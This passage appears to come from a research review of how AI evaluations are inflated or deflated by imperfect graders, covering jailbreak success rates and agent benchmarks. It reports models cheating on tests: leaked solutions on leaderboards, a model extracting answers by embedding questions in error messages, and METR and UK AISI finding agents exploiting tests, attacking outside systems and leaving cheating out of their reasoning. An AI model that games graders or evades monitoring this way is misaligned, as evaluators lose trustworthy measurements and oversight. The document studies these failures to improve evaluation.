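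Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because the source of the labels changed too. Senior engineers rated only the 15 repositories in the subset. A model tuned to their ratings labeled the other 39, so a disagreement there may be the labeling model's mistake. Wahi acknowledges that this treats a language model's labels as ground truth, which the report argues against.

The 51.9% agreement came from the best of six versions of the judge. Four rewrites of its instructions, including tighter definitions and caps on scores for known defects, left agreement on the full set between 42.6% and 46.3%, no better than the original's 46.3%. Agreement rose only in the final version, which had the judge give its reasons before its score. That version agreed on three more repositories than the original, and each was run only once, so this is weak evidence for Wahi's conclusion that the order of the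 output matters more than the wording of the rubric.

The judge also made serious errors in the code's favor. It gave one service 4 out of 5 for robustness, although the service never released memory and would crash under sustained load. A human expert gave it 1. If a judge consistently misses such faults, its scores won't steer a search away from them.

#### What the safeguards could catch

Over about 50 rounds, the automatic checks blocked or reversed 13 patches. Six of these had passed the fixed rules and the LLM reviewer but lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Step 6 caught these six because the score fell, so it can't catch a patch that raises the score for the wrong reason.

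Held-out cases have the same weakness when the same judge grades them. In a run on the 100-case suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 on 19 held-out cases. Wahi takes the similar gains as evidence that the improvement generalized. But the held-out gain was only two cases, and a phrase that fooled the judge would have raised both rates.

More test cases would help separate luck from improvement, but they take a lot of compute to run. In that run, testing used about 45 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), while diagnosing, rewriting and reviewing used about 15,000. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to search with small test suites.

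### Scaffolds that supplied the answer

Terminal-Bench gives agents command-line tasks and checks the results with software tests. Developers submit their own scaffolds to its public leaderboard. The leaderboard works like a scaffold search spread over many teams, since each can try several versions and submit the one that scores best.

Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* lists several submissions that broke the rules:

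- OB-1, from OpenBlock, had encrypted solutions stored in its program file. The organizers removed it, and OpenBlock apologized publicly.
- Pilot, from QuantFlow, uploaded each task's folder of tests while setting up the agent. QuantFlow said this was an accidental leftover from its own testing code. The organizers removed the entry and invited the company to resubmit.
- ForgeCode's agent starts by writing itself a file of notes. In several trials, it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in the notes. The organizers rescored those trials.

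Only the first of these looks deliberate from the description, but a search that compares scores would favor all three. An evaluator who borrows a top-ranked scaffold to get a model's best performance could copy the leak too.

Leaked tests do subtler damage than leaked solutions. Even if the grader works exactly as designed, a model that can see the tests can write just enough code to pass them. The weaknesses of short test suites then matter much more, because the model no longer has to rely on chance to find a wrong program that passes.

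Harbor, whose software runs Terminal-Bench trials, hosts a set of 1,000 labeled trials from Terminal-Bench 2 for testing how well LLM judges detect cheating. DebugML, a group that also published an audit of cheating agents, contributed most of them. In the set, 469 trials are labeled as harness-level cheating (the harness is the software around the model), 373 as task-level reward hacking, and 154 as clean. These numbers don't measure how often agents cheat on the leaderboard, because a set for testing cheating detectors needs many positive examples.

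A test can be vulnerable to answer leaks without a leak having occurred. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) examined the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine benchmark configurations, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Among other things, it checked whether the testing software itself had put reference answers into prompts or graders' inputs. Across its checks, the audit found widespread vulnerabilities but fewer confirmed incidents.

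### Agents that build agents

In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put an AI coding agent in charge of the whole search. The agent has 12 or 24 hours to build a second agent that uses a fixed model to solve problems in mathematics, science or programming. It can submit its work to a scoring service and learn which development problems the second agent solved. The final score comes from hidden test problems.

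The study covered 39 combinations of model and task, with three runs of each. Only five combinations beat the average of the human-designed baseline. An automated auditor flagged cheating in five runs, but Lu and colleagues report that none of the attempts inflated the final test score.

GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, made the most elaborate attempt, on the science task. It submitted a program that crashed on purpose and put a question into the error message. The scoring service returned the full message, which also contained the answer. The model repeated this for each question and extracted all 591 development questions with their answers.

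The final test used different questions, so the stolen answers didn't help. If Lu and colleagues had reported the best development score, as is common in prompt search, the same attack could have produced a perfect score. Wahi's agents gained from their cached answers because those answers were for the cases that were scored.

Cheating may even have lowered the agents' test scores. GPT-5.3-Codex's flagged run in mathematics scored 1.7% on the test, against 25.0% and 38.3% in its other two runs. Its flagged run on software bugs scored 6.0%, against about 41% in each of the others. Attacking the scoring service took time away from building a better agent, but a few runs can't establish that this caused the low scores.

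#### The auditor

The auditor is Claude Opus 4.6, working as an agent that can read a run's code, logs and results. It looks for listed signs of cheating, such as stored answers, forbidden models and tampering with the scorer, and classifies the run as clean, suspicious or cheating.

To test the auditor, Lu and colleagues needed examples of cheating, but models almost always refused a direct instruction to exploit the system. The researchers instead withheld the access key that the second agent needed to call its model, which made the task very hard to complete honestly. Seven of the eight runs then included rule violations. The auditor agreed with a human reviewer on all eight.

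Eight runs are too few to show that the auditor is reliable. An auditor that was wrong 30% of the time would get all eight right about 6% of the time. Only one of the runs was clean, so the test provides almost no evidence about how often the auditor accuses honest agents. All eight runs came from the same artificial situation. The hidden test problems and the separation of the scoring system from the agent are stronger reasons to trust the final scores than the auditor's verdicts are.

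#### More feedback, little effect on the score

Lu and colleagues also found that the number of times an agent called the scoring service was a poor predictor of its final test score. Agents did better when they worked longer and left more time between calls. This is a correlation, and stronger models may tend to work that way. But the results don't support the idea that calling the scorer more often is enough to build a better scaffold.

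The scaffolds varied widely in quality. The three agents that Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model, built for the mathematics task scored 3.3%, 31.7% and 70.0%. With differences this large, choosing the best of several scaffolds can bring a real gain, and an evaluator who ran only one search could seriously underestimate what the model can build.

### A search that reduced hacking

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that searching for higher-scoring scaffolds can also produce scaffolds that exploit their graders less. The researchers work at Weco AI, which developed the agent they studied.

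The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves a piece of code, guided by a public score. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's scaffold. The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if the solutions that the rewritten agent chooses score higher on private data, which the research agent never sees. Over eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

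Some of that rise is probably luck, since the loop kept the highest of many noisy scores. But the search also found real improvements, as the final agent did better on four outside benchmarks too. On one made up of programming contests, its score rose from 1,536 to 1,790, compared with 1,511 for the company's human-designed agent.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested for reward hacking on GPU kernels, small programs that perform single operations on a graphics chip. The search had not used any kernel tasks. Each agent tried to make kernels run faster in an isolated speed test. The researchers then put the finished kernels into programs that train neural networks and measured how much of the speedup remained. They counted a kernel as a case of reward hacking if it gained more than 2% in the isolated test and then either lost over half of that gain or crashed during training.

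| Agent | Hacking rate on 38 combinations of kernel and training program |
|---|---|
| Original | 55% |
| After 47 steps | 39% |
| After 85 steps (final) | 32% |
| Human-designed | 39% |

The fall from 55% to 32% is a drop from 21 of the 38 combinations to 12. The final agent leads the human-designed one by only three combinations. Results for the same kernel in different training programs may also be correlated, so the effective sample is probably smaller than 38. The trend is encouraging, but it comes from one of three completed searches.

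The definition also covers kernels that are fast in isolation but slow in a real program, even when the agent didn't try to game the test. An agent could lower its hacking rate by failing to speed up kernels, since those kernels can't count as hacking. The published rates don't distinguish between a rate that is low for this reason and one that is low because the agent worked more carefully.

### Why the outcomes differ

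The choice of selection score is a plausible reason for the better result. In Wahi's vocabulary case, the loop selected prompts with the same judge it was optimizing against. In the Weco system, an agent that tuned its code to quirks of the public score would tend to do worse on the private data, and the outer loop would reject it. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the current agent on the public score. A loop that selected on that score might have kept many of them. Some of these rewrites may not have been hacks, since ordinary overfitting and luck would produce the same pattern.

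Private data helps only if the shortcut stops working there, and a preamble that pleases an LLM judge would work on private data too. Srikanth and colleagues mostly avoided this by using tasks with measurable results, such as prediction accuracy, which a confident style can't improve. Mechanical scoring can still go wrong because of faults in the surrounding software, such as the default rating of 3 and the cached answers in Wahi's loops.

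Task variety may also have helped. The Weco loop averaged scores over three task families, so a trick that worked against one scorer would raise the average only slightly. Wahi's loops tuned one prompt to one suite, where a single trick could decide the result.

Some of the decline may come from a reminder that the final agent's scaffold adds to every code-writing prompt, which says that hidden data will decide the score and that robust solutions are better. An evaluator could write that reminder by hand and might get some of the same benefit without any search. A new rule against choosing lucky high scores can't be responsible, because it never changed the agent's choice when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the earlier runs. They say they can't identify which rewrites reduced the hacking.

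The final agent also patched a faulty scoring script that had marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. The fault lowered scores, so even an agent looking only for a higher score had reason to fix it, though Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a repair of a fault the agent could have exploited instead. The patch also suggests that the scaffold could alter the code that graded it, in which case another rewrite might have made the scoring more lenient.

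Wahi collected cases where a search exploited the grader it was using, whereas the kernel test measured how agents produced by a search behaved later, with a different grader. A scaffold could exploit its selection score and still hack less on new tasks. Rerunning the Weco loop once with selection on the public score, and once without the reminder about hidden data, would help show which feature made the difference.

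## Inflation in jailbreak tests and agent capability tests

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Safety testers often use programs to write and revise these prompts, and a grader, usually an LLM judge, decides which ones worked. Jailbreak testing therefore routinely runs a long automated search against an imperfect grader.

### Attack success rate

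Testers usually report an attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this is normally the share of harmful requests on a fixed list for which the attack succeeded, rather than the share of attacks that succeeded, as the name suggests. If testers make 50 attempts at each request and count the request as a success if any response passes the judge, the ASR is the same measure as pass@50.

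False positives raise the ASR even when each request gets only one response. If a share α of the responses are real successes, the expected ASR is

(1 − false negative rate) × α + false positive rate × (1 − α).

The second term can be much larger than the first. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, uses a combination of judges that flags 37.9% of safe responses and misses 16.4% of hazardous ones. With those error rates, a model that gives hazardous responses 10% of the time would score about 42%, and a model that gives them 20% of the time would score about 47%. The second model gives hazardous responses twice as often, but its score is only about five percentage points higher.

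The benchmark's developers accepted more false alarms to miss fewer hazardous responses. They warn against treating the absolute rates as precise, and they grade each system against a fixed reference system instead. The comparison cancels errors that affect all systems equally, but the developers acknowledge that errors may vary between systems and attacks.

More attempts at each request inflate the attack success rate (ASR) further, as with any pass/fail grader. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a judge with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors would produce an ASR of about 39.5% from 50 failed attempts at each request.

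### Unequal numbers of attempts

Comparing two methods is unfair if one gets more attempts than the other, even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 paper that reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one, both against Llama 2 13B. The new method got 392 responses to each request and succeeded if any one of them worked. The older method refined each prompt over 500 steps but got only one response, to the final version. A method that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392, so the two rates don't show which method is better.

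Repeating an unmodified request can work nearly as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. In a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, Llama 2 7B complied with 31% of unmodified requests when asked once, and with 88% under the best jailbreak, which used about 50 attempts per request. Chouldechova and colleagues asked the same model each unmodified request 50 times, at a setting that makes its output very random, and got 83%. The comparison is rough because they used a different judge. Some of the 83% may also be false positives, because very random output is more likely to be incoherent and their argument does not account for judge errors.

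They also tested whether this randomness makes the model comply more often. For most settings it didn't, and about 20% of single responses passed. But the share of requests with at least one pass in 49 tries rose with randomness. This can happen because the average doesn't show how passes are spread across requests. Suppose a model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80. Its ASR is 20% however many times each request is tried. If it instead complies with every request 20% of the time, its ASR is 20% for one attempt but almost 100% for 49.

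Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number of responses allowed per request could reverse the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. The first attack scored 64% with up to 25 responses, and the second scored 32% with one. When both were allowed up to five, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. The number of responses may not explain the whole reversal, because the change also cut the first attack from five separate searches to one. The researchers ran each version once.

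A higher attack success rate from more attempts isn't necessarily inflated. If a persistent user really can get a harmful answer by asking 100 times, the tester should report it. The tester should also report the number of attempts, and compare each attack with the plain request repeated the same number of times.

### Empty jailbreaks

Early jailbreak papers counted many useless responses as successes. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published attack with a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4, but got mostly vacuous or incoherent responses. They found the same with several other attacks and blamed graders that checked only whether the model had refused.

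Their own grader, StrongREJECT, scores a refusal as zero. It rates any other response for how specific and how convincing it is, rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1, and averages them. To test it, they paid five people to rate 1,361 responses produced by four models with 17 jailbreak methods, and took the median rating as the gold score. The table compares several graders with those ratings. The last column shows how well each grader's ranking of the jailbreak methods matched the human ranking on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 1 is perfect agreement.

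| Grader | Average error (scores from 0 to 1) | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| LLM asked whether the model refused | +0.35 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4 asked how harmful the response is | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| Judge from the PAIR jailbreak method | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric version | +0.01 | 0.85 |

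The last column matters most for search. Someone who used refusal phrases to choose the best jailbreak would have done no better than picking at random, and possibly worse. With only 17 methods, a correlation of −0.39 could be due to chance, so it doesn't prove that choosing by refusal phrases reliably favors bad jailbreaks.

Jailbreaks that overcome refusals may also make a model less capable, though. Souly and colleagues tested this in two ways. They applied 37 jailbreaks to requests given to Dolphin, a model trained to answer anything. Because Dolphin would answer without a jailbreak, any drop in its scores had to come from worse answers. They also applied the jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals elsewhere tended to lower performance most. A search that rewards non-refusal can therefore select prompts that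 make the answers worse, which is a case of causal Goodhart.

Souly and colleagues also simulated an attacker who chooses the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request. This attacker's average StrongREJECT score was between 0.95 and 0.99 on three models, compared with about 0.74 for the best single method on each. They concluded that these models remained highly vulnerable. The high single-method scores support that conclusion, but they used the same grader to choose the best responses and to score them, so the 0.95 to 0.99 averages may be inflated.

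The size of that inflation depends on how the grader's errors were distributed. Responses that people rated completely harmless got an average StrongREJECT score of 0.039. If many of these responses each got a small score, choosing the best of 37 would add little to the result. If 3.9% of them got full marks and the errors were independent, 77% of requests would have at least one response with full marks among 37 harmless ones.

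#### The problem in 2026

Searching for refusal phrases still produces misleading results. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests for each. They scored the results with a phrase search, a trained classifier, and Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT rubric. One family of attacks, which uses translation, had an attack success rate of 96.0% with the phrase search, 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% with the rubric. It ranked first of eight with the first two graders and last with the third. The researchers read the 50 responses selected from Vicuna and found that 31 merely restated the request in English.

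The graders differ in more than strictness. Another attack scored 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the rubric. Without human labels for every response, nobody can tell how much of each gap comes from errors and how much from different definitions of success.

In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B each unmodified request 100 times. With one response per request, the ASR had been 0% with all three graders. After 100 responses, it was 100% with the phrase search, 80% with the classifier and 50% with the rubric. When they read the responses themselves, they estimated about 42%, although they call this informal. Repetition therefore seems to have exposed many real failures, and the phrase search seems to have counted more than twice as many as there were.

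Nobody has validated Qwen3-30B as a grader for these responses, and two of the eight attacks also used it in their searches. One used it as the search judge, which could have tuned the attack to Qwen3-30B's mistakes. That attack ranked only sixth of eight with the rubric, so any advantage was too small to put it near the top.

### Errors that favor one model or attack

A judge with the same overall accuracy on two models can still make one look safer. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of each model's responses are real successes for the attacker, and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly. For the first model, the judge counts 16% of failures as successes and misses 24% of successes, so the expected attack success rate is 46%. For the second, it counts 30% of failures as successes and misses 10% of successes, so the expected rate is 60%, and the 14-point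 gap is due entirely to the judge's errors.

They cite several cases where this probably happened. Two judges often marked a harmless type of response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. In another set of results, a rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

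Judges' errors can also differ between attacks on the same model. Some attacks confuse the model into producing irrelevant or invented content, which judges may mistake for compliance. Until the researchers filtered them out, one judge passed responses that contained only a marker for an unknown word or for the end of the text. Souly and colleagues compared graders with human judgments for each attack, and found that every older grader they tested was substantially wrong about at least one. Chouldechova and colleagues don't measure false positive rates for each attack.

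In a search over attacks or prompts, these differences matter more than the average error rate. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each target model and attack.

Some inflation comes from the test requests, so better grading won't remove it. In the comparison of 17 jailbreaks, one category was meant to contain requests for political content that OpenAI's policy prohibits. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with only one of the ten requests would clearly break the policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Even when the grader correctly finds that the model complied, the tester can therefore count acceptable behavior as a safety failure.

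### Error rates of current graders

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated graders on the same human-labeled responses. HarmBench is a classifier trained for the task. The other five use an LLM judge, and Mu gave them all the same Qwen model so that any differences would come from their instructions and procedures:

- JailbreakBench asks for one overall verdict.
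- JailbreakRadar checks three criteria.
- StrongREJECT uses its rubric.
- JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.
- JailMeter first extracts the relevant parts of the response, then judges those.

The first dataset, JailbreakQR, has 400 responses from four models and five attacks. Three people labeled each response as failed, partly successful or successful, and Mu counted partial successes as successes. The second, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini and eight attacks. It leaves out refusals, so its responses are generally harder to judge. People labeled 73 responses as successful and 257 as failed.

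JADES did best on both datasets, with false positive rates of 5.8% on JailbreakQR and 3.9% on JailMeter-Eva. StrongREJECT came second on both. The next table shows three graders on JailMeter-Eva, with counts calculated from the accuracy, F1 scores and other rates that Mu reports. The last column assumes that the grader's errors are independent.

| Grader | Failures passed (of 257) | Successes missed (of 73) | Reported success rate (true rate 22.1%) | Chance of a false pass in 10 failed attempts |
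|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 10 (3.9%) | 6 (8.2%) | 23.3% | 33% |
| StrongREJECT | 15 (5.8%) | 8 (11.0%) | 24.2% | 45% |
| JailbreakBench | 30 (11.7%) | 18 (24.7%) | 25.8% | 71% |

On single responses, even JailbreakBench overstates the success rate by less than four percentage points, because its false negatives cancel more than half of its false positives. The errors cancel much less over repeated attempts, because a later attempt may make up for a missed success, while one false pass is enough to count the request as a success. A grader can therefore look well calibrated in an ordinary validation test and still badly inflate the result of a search.

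The last column is only a rough guide. Repeated attempts will inflate the ASR less if the grader's mistakes are concentrated on a few requests. A real search also draws refusals, which JailMeter-Eva leaves out and which should be easier to grade than the responses it includes. But leaving them out doesn't necessarily make the false positive rate too high, since JADES had a higher false positive rate on JailbreakQR, which includes refusals.

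JADES and JailbreakQR come from the same team, which may have used similar assumptions about success in both. Shared assumptions can't explain why JADES also led on JailMeter-Eva, which the developers of a competing grader built. Mu gives error rates for each dataset as a whole, so a tester can't use them to identify which attacks the graders overrate. The rates also come from responses that people had sampled for labeling, and a search directed by one of these graders could find responses on which that grader does much worse.

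### An agent that exploits its tests

In a jailbreak test, the tester's search usually finds the grader's mistakes, but in an agent test the model itself can look for them during a run, because it can read files, run code and inspect its surroundings. The final score doesn't show whether the model solved the task or found a way around it.

METR encountered this problem in June 2026 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks. METR summarizes such tests as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

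The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The way an evaluator counts cheating can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It solves the task honestly once, fails without cheating three times, and passes by cheating six times. Its success rate is 10% if cheating counts as failure, 25% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

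None of these methods shows what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed otherwise, and so may deflate the score. Counting it as success gives the model credit for tasks it may not be able to solve. Discarding the runs leaves a biased sample if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, because the remaining runs will come mostly from tasks it finds easier.

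METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. Any successful exploits that METR's reviewers missed would inflate the 11.3-hour figure, and any tasks the model cheated on but could have solved honestly would deflate it.

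METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. This is reasonable, but it means the time-horizon test contributed little to the conclusion. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it understood the review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions because of it.

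All three numbers come from the same evaluation data and differ only in the scoring rule, so the evaluator's search did not cause the jump from 11.3 to 270 hours. The jump does show how large an error a search could add if it favored prompts that lead to more cheating and nobody reviewed the runs.

### Cheating in UK AISI's cyber tests

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, measured how often five models tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. Each task hides a string of characters, called a flag, in a simulated computer system, and the model has to find the flag by attacking the system within stated limits. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or broke its rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

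The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's chart.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The rate for GPT-5.4 is 67 of 475 runs, and the other percentages are consistent with the same number of runs. With that many runs, the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview is probably not due to chance, although the runs include repeats of the same task and so are weaker evidence than 475 independent runs would be. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

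The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the test and probed the testing software for answers. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage but says the attempt could have worked against less secure systems. Impossible tasks are especially risky for capability scores because any pass on them must be false.

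These percentages count attempts to cheat, so they don't measure how much cheating inflated AISI's scores. An LLM monitor looked for cheating in the record of each run. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on known examples, but treats the percentages as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss cases. Staff also review the records manually before AISI publishes any capability result. As far as AISI knows, no model has cheated successfully in its published results without being caught.

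Asking the models about their actions could not reliably replace this review. They described their cheating actions as wrong less than half the time, and some described them as allowed. Their written reasoning didn't always reveal the cheating either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 left no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of a prohibited action in 40% of cases.

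At these rates, an evaluator who keeps the best of several runs has good reason to check that run for cheating. If a model tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs on every task, the chance of at least one attempt in ten independent runs would be 74%. At 7.8%, the chance would be 56%. These figures are likely to be too high for a whole benchmark, because cheating probably varies a great deal between tasks. Most attempts may also fail.

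The rates are also weak evidence about ordinary use. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes a test in which OpenAI simulated the model's use on real coding tasks from its employees. In about one task in 400, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to. OpenAI was measuring a different kind of misconduct, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Cyber tests also give a model a difficult target and an environment full of things to attack.

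### Can a prompt search select for cheating?

METR believes that the prompts in a scaffold and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. If so, a search over prompts can select for cheating without anyone intending it. Suppose that with one prompt, an agent solves 40% of tasks honestly and passes another 2% by cheating. With a second prompt, which includes an instruction not to give up, it solves 35% honestly and passes another 12% by cheating. The evaluator sees only the total scores, 42% and 47%, and keeps the second prompt. The measured score rises by five percentage points even though the share of tasks solved honestly falls by five.

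The model contributes to this error by finding the exploit, and the evaluator's search contributes by keeping the wording that makes the exploit more common. Running the chosen prompt on new tasks won't reveal the problem if those tasks have similar weaknesses.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) provides some evidence that prompt wording affects reward hacking. It gives agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. Across seven leading agents, a judge classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, and agents often submitted exploits that they had recognized as invalid. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by 6.2 percentage points. A search that selected for the score might well remove such a reminder, since the shortcuts raise the score. But the researchers chose the prompt wordings themselves, so the test doesn't show what a search would select. The tasks are also synthetic and were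 built to tempt the agents.

No published study seems to have directly measured how often an evaluator's prompt search selects for an agent's exploits. The closest reported case is the keyword-filled preamble in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, but that agent was only following its instructions. Srikanth and colleagues found less hacking after a scaffold search, but their search selected on private data. An evaluator who selects on an exploitable score could get the opposite result.

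Evaluators could measure the effect with records they already collect. They would run an ordinary prompt search, keep every run, and count honest passes and cheating separately for each prompt. If the agent cheated more under the winning prompts than under the average prompt, and the difference grew with the search budget, the search would be selecting for exploits. Reading the prompts wouldn't be enough because, as Wahi notes, the effect of a small change in wording can be hard to predict. Reviewers would also have to check runs that their monitor had passed. Otherwise, a prompt that made cheating harder to detect would seem to make the agent more honest.

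## How grading errors can hide real capability

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. An inflated score may lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards, but an alarming result also gives people a reason to check it. A deflated score makes the model look safe, so the developer may release it with weaker safeguards, and nobody has an obvious reason to reread the failures. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are a developer's arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy.

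When a grader marks an answer wrong, people tend to blame the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a test suite for coding agents that revive old software. While building and auditing it, the researchers found 28 defects in their graders, including 24 false negatives and two false positives. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model for the discrepancy.

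### How a capability goes missing

A false negative hides a success directly. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model solves at least half of 100 dangerous tasks. The model solves 60, but the grader rejects a quarter of the correct solutions and accepts no wrong ones. The score is 45%, so the developer adds no safeguards.

Graders that follow fixed rules often make this kind of error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grading errors in model training, reports that such graders almost never pass a wrong answer in mathematics, but fail 7% to 14% of correct ones on average. On general science questions, they fail 42% to 65% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct and had usually been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Wahi had a similar problem with contracts. The scoring script compared the agent's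 quotation with a reference passage. It counted the different words that appeared in both, divided by the number that appeared in at least one of them, and required a score of at least 0.5. If the reference has 40 different words and the agent quotes only the 15 that state the obligation, the correct answer scores 0.375 and fails.

In a search, errors like these can also make the evaluator discard a better method. One of Wahi's patches asked the agent for a list of findings instead of a single structured record. The findings were correct, but the scoring script couldn't read a list and crashed. Depending on how the surrounding software handled the crash, the run either stopped or scored 0%, and a zero made the loop undo the patch. A partial failure is harder to notice. If a new scaffold raises true success from 40% to 60% but puts half its correct results where the grader doesn't check, it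 will score 30%, and the evaluator will keep the old scaffold.

False passes can hide capability too, because they end the search early. Suppose a model solves a task on 5% of attempts, the grader passes 5% of wrong answers, and the evaluator stops at the first pass. The accepted answer will be correct only 51% of the time. If an expert then marks the false passes as failures, the model will get credit for 51% of such tasks, although it would have solved 99% of them within 100 attempts. METR's rule of counting exploits as failures carries the same risk when a model that could have solved the task finds an exploit first. Human experts who checked accepted answers for *Mining or Synthesis?* found more false passes on problems where the model had needed more attempts, so this loss probably falls mostly on hard tasks. Evaluators can avoid the loss by resuming the search after rejecting a false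 pass.

False passes can also hide capability when an evaluator is choosing prompts and scaffolds. If they raise the first scaffold's score to 95%, the evaluator sees little room for improvement and may never try the scaffold that would have shown the model's real ability.

In tests of dangerous knowledge, an LLM judge may also refuse to grade an answer. If the scoring software records anything other than a clear pass as a failure, a refusal can turn a successful answer into a recorded failure. Suppose one prompt gets 50 harmful, usable answers in 100 attempts, and the judge refuses to grade half of them. A second prompt gets 30 successful but vaguer answers in 100 attempts, and the judge refuses to grade three. The scores are 25% and 27%, so the evaluator keeps the weaker prompt.

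Mu used an uncensored model as the judge to reduce such refusals. The comparison didn't include an ordinary judge, so it doesn't show how many successes a refusing judge would have hidden. Evaluators can count refusals if the software records them separately from failures.

### Real jailbreaks that the grader rejected

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in a large jailbreak search. Working with FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, they tested 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques on leading models. GPT-5.4-mini scored each response for compliance, relevance to the request, and how much of a list of expected harmful content it covered. A response counted as a success only if all three scores were high enough.

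Requiring an attempted jailbreak to pass three checks keeps out false positives but adds false negatives. If each check passed 92% of real jailbreaks and the errors were independent, only 78% would pass all three.

Members of FAR.AI's red team labeled 600 attempts by hand to check the grader. The grader had passed 8 of the 354 failed attempts, a false positive rate of 2.3%. It had missed 58 of the 246 real jailbreaks, a false negative rate of 23.6%, and the misses varied by subject.

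| Domain | Real jailbreaks | Missed by the grader | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 60 | 20 | 33.3% |
| Explosives | 52 | 14 | 26.9% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 48 | 11 | 22.9% |
| Chemical | 42 | 8 | 19.0% |
| Cyber | 44 | 5 | 11.4% |

The biology figure has a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 46%. The labelers were not experts in these subjects. They checked whether a response was relevant, specific and detailed enough for an expert to assess, but not whether it was accurate.

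#### What the sampling does to the rates

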